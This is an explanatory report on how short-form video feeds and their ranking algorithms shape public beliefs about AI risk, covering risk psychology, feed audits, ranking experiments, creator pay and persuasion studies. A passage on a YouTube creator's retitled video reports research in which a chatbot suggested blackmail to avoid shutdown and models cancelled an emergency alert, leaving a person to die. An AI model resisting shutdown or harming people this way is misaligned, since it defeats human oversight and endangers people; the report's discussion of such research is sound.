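# How short-form social media shapes public beliefs about AI risk and capability

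## Short-form feeds and how people judge risks

Short-form videos are vertical clips, usually between a few seconds and about three minutes long, that people watch in an endless stream, mostly on phones. TikTok made the format popular, and Instagram and YouTube followed with Reels and Shorts. The people who publish the videos, known as creators, often earn an income from them. Some clips show what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, and others warn that AI will take jobs or escape human control. Whether these clips change what the public believes depends on how they reach viewers and on how people judge dangers they have not experienced themselves, which psychologists had studied for decades before TikTok.

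### A stream that software chooses

Short clips predate TikTok. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, points to Vine, an app that offered them from 2013 to 2017, in *From broadcast news to streaming and platforms* (2026). TikTok differed in who picks the next clip. On the Facebook and Instagram of the early 2010s, users largely built their own feeds (the streams of posts a platform shows them) by adding friends or following accounts. TikTok's main feed, the For You page, doesn't require either. Its software records how a user behaves, predicts which video on the platform that user will most want next, and plays it, whoever made it.

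The best public figures on this shift come from the US government's antitrust case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reported that Americans spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. They spend most of their Instagram time on Reels, which come entirely from accounts they don't follow. On TikTok, the For You page takes up more than 70% of the time. The share of Instagram time that Americans spent on Reels more than tripled between February 2023 and January 2025.

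The court also concluded that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube now have nearly identical main features, and that creators often post the same video to all four. That conclusion suited Meta, which won the case by counting TikTok and YouTube as rivals. But TikTok had told Australian regulators much the same, calling its own videos, Reels and Shorts "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". So findings about how people respond to a TikTok clip probably apply to the same clip on Reels. Findings about Facebook posts from 2020 or twenty-minute YouTube videos are less likely to apply to short clips. Much of the research on social media and belief concerns those older posts and longer videos.

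A post used to reach mostly its creator's followers and the people they reshared it to. In the new kind of feed, someone's first video can reach millions if the software predicts that people will watch it. What viewers see also depends less on what they chose to follow, so someone who has never followed an account about AI can still see AI videos every day.

*What's Political on TikTok?* (Greenfield, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of their own feeds people considered political. In the summer of 2023, 366 American TikTok users installed a browser extension, scrolled through at least 40 videos in their feeds and marked the political ones. On average they marked 16.85%. Explicitly political clips made up about 6% of all the videos, and participants classed the rest of those they marked as "implicitly political". The feeds overlapped more than one might expect given how personalised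 they are, since 37% of viewings were of videos that more than one participant saw. An earlier analysis from the same project, *Perceiving Politics on TikTok* (Greenfield, Wang and Metaxa, 2025), reports that few of the news clips came from official news accounts, even when a clip was copied whole from a broadcast. The participants were paid volunteers, not a representative sample, and the data are three years old, but the results suggest that any one policy subject, including AI, makes up a small share of most people's viewing.

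### How many people watch

TikTok claims over a billion users worldwide, according to AFP's *TikTok* (2026). The analytics firm Sensor Tower put the number at more than two billion a month in the first quarter of 2026, according to Jing Daily's *TikTok tops 2 billion users, shop GMV climbs 94% in 2025* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that Instagram has two billion daily users. YouTube Shorts average 200 billion views a day, according to YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026).

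Company figures like these tend to be too high. The TikTok USDS Joint Venture, which took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, says it has more than 200 million American users. But Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (2026) reports that only 37% of US adults say they use the app, or roughly 100 million people. Adding every US teenager would not close the gap, though duplicate accounts and people who open the app once a month might. View counts are also a loose measure. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time a Short starts to play, with no minimum watch time, so a clip that someone skips after half a second still counts.

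Surveys give a steadier picture of who gets news where. The American columns below come from Pew Research Center's August 2026 survey of 5,166 adults, with the news figures taken from its *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026). The last column comes from the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which covers 48 markets.

| Platform | US adults who use it | US adults who regularly get news there | People in 48 markets who use it for news |
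|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 84% | 34% | 34% |
| Facebook | 70% | 40% | 43% |
| Instagram | 51% | 23% | 26% |
| TikTok | 37% | 20% | 20% |

Across those 48 markets, social media and video networks are now the most widely used source of news, at 54%, ahead of television (52%) and news organisations' own sites and apps (51%). TikTok's share in the United States was 3% in 2020. Among Americans under 30, 39% regularly get news on TikTok, compared with 4% of those 65 and over.

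The table counts platforms, not formats, which matters most for YouTube. Among people who watch news videos there, 23% watch some longer than twenty minutes each week, according to the Reuters Institute. On TikTok, the most common length is under two minutes. Of those who get news on TikTok, 54% say they mostly see it while they are there for other reasons, compared with 55% on Instagram and 40% on YouTube, where a majority go for news on purpose. A short-form feed can therefore reach people who would never open an article about AI, but at a time when they are not looking for information.

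### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic, with Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, asked several groups of lay Americans and a panel of risk experts to rate the riskiness of thirty activities and technologies. The experts' ratings followed annual death tolls closely, while the laypeople's followed them only loosely. For example, members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous item, just ahead of cars. The experts ranked cars first and nuclear power twentieth.

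It would be natural to conclude that the League's members had their facts wrong. But when the researchers asked how many people nuclear power kills in an ordinary year, the members gave one of the lowest estimates on the list. What set it apart for them was the number they expected to die in a disastrous year. (This bodes ill for anyone who hopes to calm such fears by reciting the ordinary death toll.)

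Slovic's group went on to study some ninety hazards and asked people about qualities other than the number of deaths. A 1985 article, *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, describes some of the results. Respondents thought dynamite was deadly but fairly controllable. They thought the harms of microwave ovens were delayed and poorly understood, but also voluntary and unlikely to be catastrophic. They dreaded nuclear power and saw its risks as involuntary, uncontrollable, unknown, unfairly distributed, probably fatal and potentially catastrophic. Cars kill far more people every year but evoked few of these concerns.

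These qualities tend to go together. For example, people who consider a hazard uncontrollable usually consider it catastrophic too. Slovic used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such clusters, to reduce the list to two factors, which the public-health blog The Pump Handle (2013) summarises. Dread covers lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity covers hazards that are new, poorly understood by science or slow to cause harm. Dread mattered more than unfamiliarity. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it.

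These results compare hazards using group averages, which hide a lot of disagreement. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later argued that, among individuals, the same qualities account for only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk. Only an experiment, not a correlation across ninety hazards, can show whether a clip that makes AI look uncontrollable will make the viewer more afraid.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. A feed that shows someone five clips of misbehaving chatbots in a week could therefore make such incidents seem common even if they are rare.

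### How a small event becomes a large worry

Worry also spreads from person to person. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues asked why risks that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and damage society and the economy. Their framework borrows from communications engineering the idea of a signal passing through stations that strengthen, weaken or distort it.

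A 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia illustrates the steps. Scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and families handled the glowing caesium powder from inside it. Four people died, and the International Atomic Energy Agency counted 249 contaminated people.

Almost everyone else learned of the accident through signals, meaning reports, pictures and rumours. Signals can suggest how well a hazard is controlled, as well as how many people it harmed. The machine had been left unguarded and the leak had gone unnoticed for about two weeks, which suggested poor control. Signals also have a stronger effect when there are many of them, when experts disagree in public and when the story is told dramatically.

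The signal then passed through what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations, which can be scientists, journalists, government agencies, campaign groups or circles of friends. Each station passes on some details and drops others, interprets what is left, attaches its own values and checks its interpretation against what its peers think. The public then responds, as in Goiânia, where more than 100,000 people queued for radiation checks.

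The last stage is the secondary effects, which fall on people the radiation never touched. Buyers avoided farm goods from the region, and hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned its residents away. These effects, which also include new laws, lawsuits and lost trust, can spread to other places and industries, and can themselves become events that send out new signals. Stations can also damp a signal, as with radon gas in homes, which causes many lung cancers but seldom alarms anybody.

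"The Social Amplification of Risk" (1988) describes people and institutions as stations that pass on and alter information about risks. Short-form feeds add another station, ranking software, which chooses clips by estimating whether a particular user will keep watching, whereas a newspaper editor at least sometimes considers whether a story is important. Depending on those estimates, a creator's forty-second retelling of an AI incident may reach ten million people or two hundred.

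The framework has a weakness that matters more for AI than for radiation. Describing a risk as amplified assumes that it has a true size. Death tolls give a rough measure of that size for cars, but no comparable measure exists for existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Experts' estimates of that risk differ widely, and the framework alone can't show whether a frightened public has exaggerated the danger or understood it. The framework also lists the steps of amplification without estimating how large each one is.

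### Reach times effect

A cruder piece of arithmetic helps with size. Call the number of times people see a video its reach, and the average change that one viewing makes in a belief or intention its effect per view. Then, roughly:

total influence ≈ reach × effect per view

A video's total influence depends on both how many people see it and what share of them it persuades, so it can't be judged only by its view count or by how alarming or false it is. In an invented example, a grim, well-argued clip that persuades 2% of its 50,000 viewers persuades 1,000 people. A breezy clip that persuades only one viewer in 2,000 persuades 10,000 people if it gets 20 million views. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used this logic in 2024 to compare kinds of vaccine content on Facebook.

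Multiplying views by effect per view gives only an approximate total. A tenth viewing may have less effect than the first, or more if the message needs repeating. Experimenters usually measure effect per view on people they have assigned to watch, whereas a feed shows a video to people who are predicted to enjoy it, many of whom may already agree with it. The calculation also leaves out the later steps that Kasperson and colleagues describe. For example, a clip may change few minds directly but prompt a television report or a question in a parliament.

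It also matters whether feeds affect salience, belief or policy preference. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds. Belief is what they take to be true, for instance that AI can write working software or that it will probably destroy jobs. Policy preference is what they want governments to do. Pollsters measure these with different questions, and one can change without the others. In a study of the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found that the issues voters called most important closely matched those the news media had covered most. This is evidence about salience, but it does not show that the coverage changed anyone's opinion on those issues.

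The importance people give AI, their beliefs about it and the policies they support could each change without the others. Someone might scroll past thirty AI clips in a month and begin to name AI among the country's main problems without changing any belief about it. Someone else might watch a demonstration and come away thinking AI is more capable, but feel no more worried. A person can think AI is dangerous and still oppose a law that would slow it down, for fear that another country would get ahead. Some people who support a proposed AI law when a pollster reads it out would never have raised the subject themselves, so a large majority can favour a measure that decides very few votes.

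## How feeds choose videos and how creators adapt

A video's reach depends partly on ranking software and partly on creators, who notice which of their clips did well and make more like them. Platforms keep the details of their software secret, but engineers from the big companies present the general method at conferences, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains it for lay readers in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

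### From a pool of candidates to a wide release

Scoring every video on TikTok each time someone swipes would take too long, so a fast, rough step first cuts the library down to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then predicts how this user would react to each one, such as how likely they are to like it and how many seconds they will watch. It relies mostly on behaviour, so if people with a similar viewing history finished similar videos, it predicts that this user will too. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos, counting skips. Age and location help with a new user, but they matter much less once that record builds up.

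The platform multiplies each predicted reaction by a weight, which sets how much that reaction counts, and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted reaction)

The videos with the highest scores go to the top of the feed, after adjustments such as spreading out clips by the same creator.

Platforms choose how much weight to give each signal, and changing the weights changes which videos people see. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and creators responded with misleading and sometimes sexualised thumbnails. YouTube then switched to expected watch time. In 2018 Facebook adopted a score built from likes, comments, reshares and emoji reactions, hoping to show people more posts from friends and family. For a while an angry-face reaction counted as much as five likes. By 2019 the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely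 than others to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

TikTok's version became public in 2021, when Ben Smith of the New York Times obtained an internal document. The company had four goals for its algorithm, according to Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*: value to the user, long-term value to the user, value to the creator and value to the platform. Gizmodo reprinted the equation, which in slightly tidier notation is:

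score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times report didn't define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that P is a predicted probability, E an estimated number of seconds and V the value, or weight, TikTok gives the reaction. The document described its equation as "highly simplified". It is also five years old, so it is better evidence of the kind of calculation TikTok performs than of its current settings.

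Suppose two clips about the same AI experiment, a calm explainer and an alarming retelling, compete for one place in someone's feed. The numbers below are invented.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Calm explainer | Alarming clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10 | 6% | 4% |
| Chance of a comment | 20 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Expected watch time | 1 per second | 14 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Chance of playing at all | 2 | 70% | 80% |
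| Score | | 16.1 | 23.4 |

The alarming clip ranks higher, although this viewer is more likely to like the explainer. Almost all of the gap in score comes from seven extra seconds of watch time. With these numbers, the explainer would rank higher only if a like counted for more than 375 seconds of watch time.

The formula has no term for fear, accuracy or importance, so alarm helps a video only as far as it keeps people watching. If another viewer usually swipes away from frightening clips after nine seconds, the alarming clip scores only 11.4 for that viewer and the explainer scores higher. Being short can also help a video. TikTok's documentation describes watching a video to the end as a strong signal, which probably explains why clips under 15 seconds still dominated the platform in 2023, after TikTok had dropped its old limit on length.

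A new video has no record of viewer reactions, so the model relies mainly on its description, sound and images. The platform therefore shows it to a limited test audience and uses their reactions to update its predictions. If they watch to the end, the predictions for similar users rise and the platform shows the video to more people. If they swipe away, its spread stalls. Neither TikTok nor YouTube publishes the size of the test audience, and the exact thresholds that creators cite, often two or three hundred views, are unconfirmed.

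Employees can also choose videos to promote. Forbes reported in January 2023 that TikTok staff could "heat" videos to increase their views, and that these videos accounted for 1 to 2% of daily views.

### What audits of TikTok and Shorts found

Outsiders can't see a feed's weights or predictions, so researchers audit it by creating accounts that behave like people with a fixed interest and recording what the platform shows them. Short video deserves more of this research than it has had. *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms* (Li, Ai and Hassan, 2025) reviewed 296 studies of misleading video, of which only 27% covered short-form platforms.

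Audit results also go out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated audits that other teams had run more than three years earlier. In January and February 2025 they sent pairs of new accounts through the For You page, in four sessions of 250 videos. One account in each pair served as a control, while the other liked certain videos, followed their creators or watched for longer. Watching changed the feed most, whereas following a creator had the largest effect in the earlier audits. The effect of watching grew when an account watched a video for longer or more than once.

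Some of that difference may come from the method. The team found that the follow feature didn't seem to work on TikTok's website, even for ordinary accounts, and that comparing feeds in a different way could produce a completely different result. The replication took about nine months of one person's work.

Some of the same researchers then studied what TikTok shows people interested in a controversial subject. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues simulated 68 American users aged 18 to 24 and recorded more than 80,000 videos. Most accounts had one subject (flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics) and a position for or against. To build a profile, an account searched for its subject and watched 25 matching videos in full, liking and bookmarking each one. It then scrolled the For You page for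 up to an hour a day over 15 days. A language model read each video's description and transcript and decided whether the simulated user would watch it or skip it after a second or two. The accounts also watched cooking videos as a neutral comparison.

Accounts saw far more videos on some subjects than on others. Eight accounts that had shown an interest only in climate change saw a total of six climate videos in 15 days. Eight vaccination accounts saw 126 videos on their subject, and eight flat-earth accounts saw 735. In all three groups, cooking videos eventually took over. Eight politics accounts saw 5,117 political videos, about 640 each, and after the first day politics usually filled 60 to 80% of their feeds. When another set of accounts started with an interest in both cooking and a controversial subject, cooking dominated from the beginning, including during most of the politics accounts'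 viewing.

A shortage of videos can't fully explain this, since the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics are about equally popular. TikTok may be holding back subjects that attract misinformation, or videos about them may hold real viewers' attention less well. An outside audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

Accounts that watched videos from one political side were mostly shown more from that side, with an occasional video from the other. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues ran four more accounts that watched both sides equally, and these were shown mostly left-leaning videos. Audits around the 2024 election had found a tilt towards the right, so the direction of the tilt may depend on the news at the time.

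YouTube Shorts moves viewers away from politics even faster, at least when it has no data on them. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) started from about 4,500 videos on the South China Sea dispute, Taiwan's 2024 election or general subjects. They opened each video in a browser with no login or history and scrolled through the next 50 recommendations. They did this three times, watching each clip for 3 seconds, 15 seconds or up to 60 seconds, and collected 685,842 videos in total. After a political clip, the next recommendation was almost unrelated to its subject, regardless of watch time. Entertainment came to dominate the recommendations, and joyful clips became more common while angry or fearful ones became rarer.

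The language model that labelled emotions agreed with human labels only about two-thirds of the time on test data, so small differences in mood mean little. Labelling errors are much less likely to explain the sudden change of subject. In a second audit of 11,000 Shorts, which compared images and captions, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) found that recommendations drifted further from the starting topic when it was the South China Sea than when it was a general subject (*A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*). Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) report that Shorts also moves viewers towards popular and less varied videos sooner than long-form YouTube does (*Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms*).

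These results suggest that short-form feeds don't push everyone towards frightening material. A new Shorts user gets cheerful entertainment, and a simulated TikTok user interested in climate change gets recipes. But someone who shows an interest in US politics on TikTok gets hundreds of political videos in two weeks. None of these audits included AI as a subject, so they don't show which pattern AI videos follow. If TikTok treats AI like politics, a day spent watching AI clips could fill a feed with them, but if it treats AI like climate change, they would almost disappear.

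Nearly all of this evidence predates the January 2026 sale of TikTok's American business. The Chinese seller, ByteDance, keeps 19.9% of the new joint venture, and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX and the software company Oracle together hold 45%. The venture is "retraining, testing, and updating" the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, according to the Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a legal opinion that allows the app back on federal employees' work phones.

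The department's lawyers based this on a letter from the venture's own general counsel. Investors in TikTok's competitors are challenging the deal in court, and in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) they allege that ByteDance and the American unit still have a deep "operational relationship". Reuters had earlier reported, citing unnamed sources, that ByteDance would keep the US business operations but give up control of the data, content and algorithm. No independent audit of the retrained feed seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether Americans now see a different mix of videos from the one Pecher's team recorded.

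### Experiments that changed real feeds

Audits use simulated users, so they can't show whether a feed changes people's beliefs. Several teams have instead altered real users' feeds and then surveyed those users. The teams ran these experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, not on TikTok or Shorts.

In the largest test, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. They gave a random share of these users chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. Political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources became more common in their feeds on both platforms, and on Facebook they saw fewer posts with insults or slurs and more from politically moderate friends. The team found no significant effect on how far apart people stood on issues,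 how much they disliked the other party or how much they knew about politics.

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked about 800 Twitter users about the tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for them and the tweets they would have seen in chronological order. Their paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, reports that 62% of the algorithm's political picks expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological political tweets. Users also said that the algorithm's political picks made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those picks to the chronological ones. The study directly measured what the ranking showed people and how they felt right after reading it, but not whether weeks of such tweets have a lasting effect. When the team reranked tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and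 hostility fell, though the new ranking may also have shown people more of their own side.

Changing how a feed ranks posts for ten days can slightly shift how people feel about the opposing political party. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser tool that reordered X feeds as people scrolled, without the company's help. They tested it on about 1,250 participants during the 2024 presidential campaign. The tool moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party down in some participants' feeds and up in others'. On a 100-point scale from cold to warm, people who saw fewer such posts became about two points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became about two points cooler. Chenyan Jia, one of the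 researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the tool removed nothing and that participants couldn't tell it had changed the order.

The clearest effects on political opinions come from another experiment on X, described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and their views on the war in Ukraine shifted in a conservative direction. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one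 showed no comparable change.

That asymmetry helps explain Meta's result. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, X's algorithm showed people more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, and some users began to follow the activists. They still followed those accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so their chronological feeds continued to show the activists' posts. Facebook's users had been using ranked feeds for about a decade by 2020. Switching off the algorithm for three months could not undo any effect it had already had on their opinions or their lists of friends and pages.

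Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that, while the experiment was running, Meta made emergency changes to its feeds around the election to reduce misinformation. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an algorithm adjusted to show less misinformation than usual, which may be why untrustworthy posts were more common in the chronological feed.

The studies also tested different things. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on dislike of the other party, which Piccardi's team did shift. But Piccardi's tool targeted hostile posts and left the rest of the feed alone, while X's own algorithm changed the whole mix. It makes sense that the tool affected hostility while the algorithm affected which issues people thought important, which is closer to salience. The effects of a few points are averages among existing X users, and the politics of X's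 owner may make it a poor guide to other platforms.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to short video. A chronological feed on Facebook or X still shows people posts from accounts they chose, but TikTok's main feed never relied on those accounts, so there is no comparable feed to go back to. The closest equivalent may be the option TikTok offers in the European Union, where the law requires it, to replace personal recommendations with videos that are popular locally and worldwide. A randomised trial of that option would be much better evidence about short video than another experiment on X.

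### What creators get paid for

TikTok's software looks for an audience for each video separately, so a creator's view counts vary widely. A 2022 analysis described in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos get 76% of its views, and that its most popular video gets, on average, 64 times as many views as its median one. The figures for YouTube were 73% and 40 times. Creators who live on income from their videos have good reason to study their rare hits and repeat whatever seems to have caused them, even if much of the cause was luck.

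Platforms' payment rules add to the pressure. Under the terms TikTok published in 2025 for its Creator Rewards Program, creators must be adults with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Only original videos longer than a minute earn money, and TikTok counts only For You views that last at least five seconds. The rate per view depends on factors such as how long people watch, how much they react and whether the video matches what users search for.

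YouTube shares its advertising income instead. Under its 2025 terms, creators qualify with 1,000 subscribers and either 10 million Shorts views in 90 days or 4,000 hours of viewing of longer videos in a year. Creators keep 55% of the income from adverts shown with their long videos. Adverts in the Shorts feed run between clips, so YouTube pools the income, sets some aside for music rights and allocates the rest by each creator's share of views. Creators keep 45% of their allocation. YouTube pays only for what it calls engaged views, from people who chose to keep watching, and not for every view in its public count.

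Neither company pays creators for changing people's minds or for being right. A video that two million people half watch will usually earn more than one that 20,000 people finish and remember for years.

Shorts views pay badly even so. Creators commonly report a few cents per thousand, compared with a few dollars per thousand for longer videos. Many therefore depend on sponsors, and Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that brand deals supplied about 70% of creators' income. A sponsor typically pays a fixed fee that reflects the creator's usual reach, so views still matter, but so does a reputation that a toothpaste company can live with. That probably discourages some creators from the most lurid material. (Sponsors also include campaign groups, some of which pay for warnings about AI.)

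People adapt what they post to likes and shares as well as to money. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. When someone's outraged tweets got more likes and retweets than usual, that person tended to express more outrage the next day. The effect was small, though it could build up over months of posting. Doubling this feedback was associated with roughly a 2 to 3% rise in outrage. Users in politically extreme networks posted more outrage in general, but likes changed their behaviour less.

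We can't tell from the tweets alone whether likes caused the outrage, because something else, such as a news event, could have increased both. So the researchers also ran experiments on a mock version of Twitter where they controlled the likes. Participants chose between outraged and neutral posts, and those who got more likes for outrage learned to choose it more often.

This is good evidence that feedback shapes what ordinary people write. The effect could be stronger among professional video creators, who watch their numbers more closely and have more at stake. But feedback may affect creators differently on TikTok. Greenfield and colleagues cite a study of populist right-wing parties there, in which humour and entertainment seemed to drive engagement more than extreme content did. Pecher and colleagues, however, cite a German election study that found more engagement for videos expressing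 negative emotions. Creators who copy what works might therefore become angrier or just funnier.

### The word "murder"

Titles are the easiest part of a video to change, and they matter a lot on long-form YouTube because viewers have to choose a video before watching it. YouTube lets creators test up to three thumbnails on different viewers, and in 2025 it announced the same for titles. It picks the winner by watch time, so a title that gets clicks from people who leave immediately shouldn't win.

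The best evidence on what wins such contests comes from text. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed headline tests from the news site Upworthy, which had shown different headlines for the same story to random groups of readers. Across about 105,000 headlines, each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. That is a noticeable gain for a publisher with millions of readers, but too small to make an unpopular story popular.

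Drew Spartz posts long videos about AI safety to more than 300,000 subscribers on the YouTube channel Species. At an event for creators in Berkeley, California, he described a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

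The new title referred to a real result in the paper. Anthropic's researchers had built a further scenario, which they described as extremely contrived, in which a chatbot could cancel an emergency alert and leave a trapped executive to die. Many of the models they tested cancelled the alert. Viewers who saw only the title would not learn how artificial the set-up was.

It's hard to say how much the word itself affected views. Spartz changed one title on one video and compared the views before and after. Videos sometimes take off weeks late for unrelated reasons, and creators don't tell conference audiences about title changes that had no effect. A randomised test with YouTube's tool would be stronger evidence. Still, it's plausible that the new title helped. A title that gets more people to click and stay raises the predicted watch time, so YouTube recommends the video more widely, and a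 modest advantage can grow into a large one.

Videos in a short-form feed play automatically, and viewers decide within a second or two whether to swipe, so hardly anyone chooses a video by its title. The opening words and on-screen text serve the purpose of a title, so a creator who learned Spartz's lesson would put the murder in the first sentence. Spartz has since turned from AI industry news towards stories about how a superhuman AI might take over, because, he says, "telling stories" about disaster appeals to "the most primal caveman emotion".

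## How far a short video changes a viewer's beliefs

A video's view count doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind. To measure that, researchers randomly assign people to watch either the video or something else, then ask both groups the same questions. They usually report the gap between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. Persuasive videos often have an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, which would move someone from ahead of 50% of people to ahead of about 54%.

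### Video against text

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested the common assumption that video persuades better than writing. In the first experiment, 4,266 Americans each responded to four messages from a set of 48 professional political adverts on topics such as healthcare and the minimum wage. In the second, 3,343 each responded to three from a set of 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each message, a participant watched the video, read a transcript that also described the visuals, or saw neither.

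The team then asked two kinds of question. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, for example, they asked whether Sanders had really said this and whether public college should be free.

| Difference, in standard deviations | Political adverts | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events happened, video compared with transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video compared with transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
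| Agreement with the message, transcript compared with nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Compared with a transcript, video made people more confident that an event had happened but was only slightly more persuasive. Across all 72 messages, video's largest advantage in persuasion was smaller than its smallest advantage in believability. Adding the last two rows gives a clip's effect compared with no message, about 0.15 standard deviations for the adverts and 0.25 for the Covid clips. Watching an advert once also raised the importance people gave its subject by 0.15, about as much as it changed their opinions.

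Short videos about AI are probably better at convincing viewers that something happened than at changing their opinions. A clip of a robot folding laundry only needs viewers to believe that the robot did it. A clip arguing that AI will escape human control needs them to accept a conclusion, and video is only slightly more persuasive than text. Its advantage may be even smaller over a good article, which is livelier than the transcripts Wittenberg and colleagues tested. They used genuine footage, so their results don't show how well a faked demonstration would work.

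AI-generated video doesn't seem to have a special advantage over text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment on foreign policy attitudes, compared an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text alone and a short text. The researchers expected the video to arouse the strongest emotions and shift policy preferences the most, but its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text alone and slightly weaker than those of the text with images. All three long versions beat the short text on every measure except attentiveness. If detail matters more than the medium, a forty-second clip is at a disadvantage because it has little room for detail.

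### Experiments with real TikTok clips

Political adverts and YouTube clips shown one at a time in a survey only roughly resemble a short-form feed. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (*Foreign influencer operations*, 2026) came closer by building a copy of the TikTok app and recruiting about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some saw real TikToks by influencers who praise China, some clips from Chinese state media, and others only entertainment or nature videos. One participant in five had to watch every video in full, while the rest could swipe as usual.

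Influencer videos made viewers more favourable to China, whether or not they could swipe. State media videos lowered favourability among viewers who could swipe. Each extra minute of influencer video raised favourability by 0.1 points on a four-point scale, and each extra minute of state media lowered it by 0.05. The most persuasive influencer clips showed modern cities, electric vehicles and infrastructure, and influencers were especially effective at convincing viewers that China's economy is technologically advanced. The least effective state media clips criticised the United States or showed off Chinese power. The experiment can't separate the effect of the presenter from that of the message, since influencers and state media made different kinds of video.

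People who could swipe away watched 28% of the average influencer clip. If the effect grows in proportion to viewing time, a one-minute clip would raise favourability by about 0.03 points on the four-point scale. This estimate is crude, but it reflects ordinary feed viewing better than a figure from people who had to watch to the end. None of the videos affected whether people clicked to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen killings.

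A clip can also change opinions without making an argument. *TikTok "edits" can reshape how voters see politicians, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Kevin Munger and Valerie Li on "edits", which are montages of a public figure set to dramatic music. In June 2024, they showed some of their 2,303 American participants three edits, of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Trump's rating rose by 2.2 or 3.1 points out of 100, depending on which Trump edit people saw, while Biden's did not change significantly. The researchers suspect this was because the Trump edits were better made. Piccardi's team shifted feelings towards the opposing party by about as much by reordering feeds for ten days, but Munger and Li asked their questions immediately after the videos.

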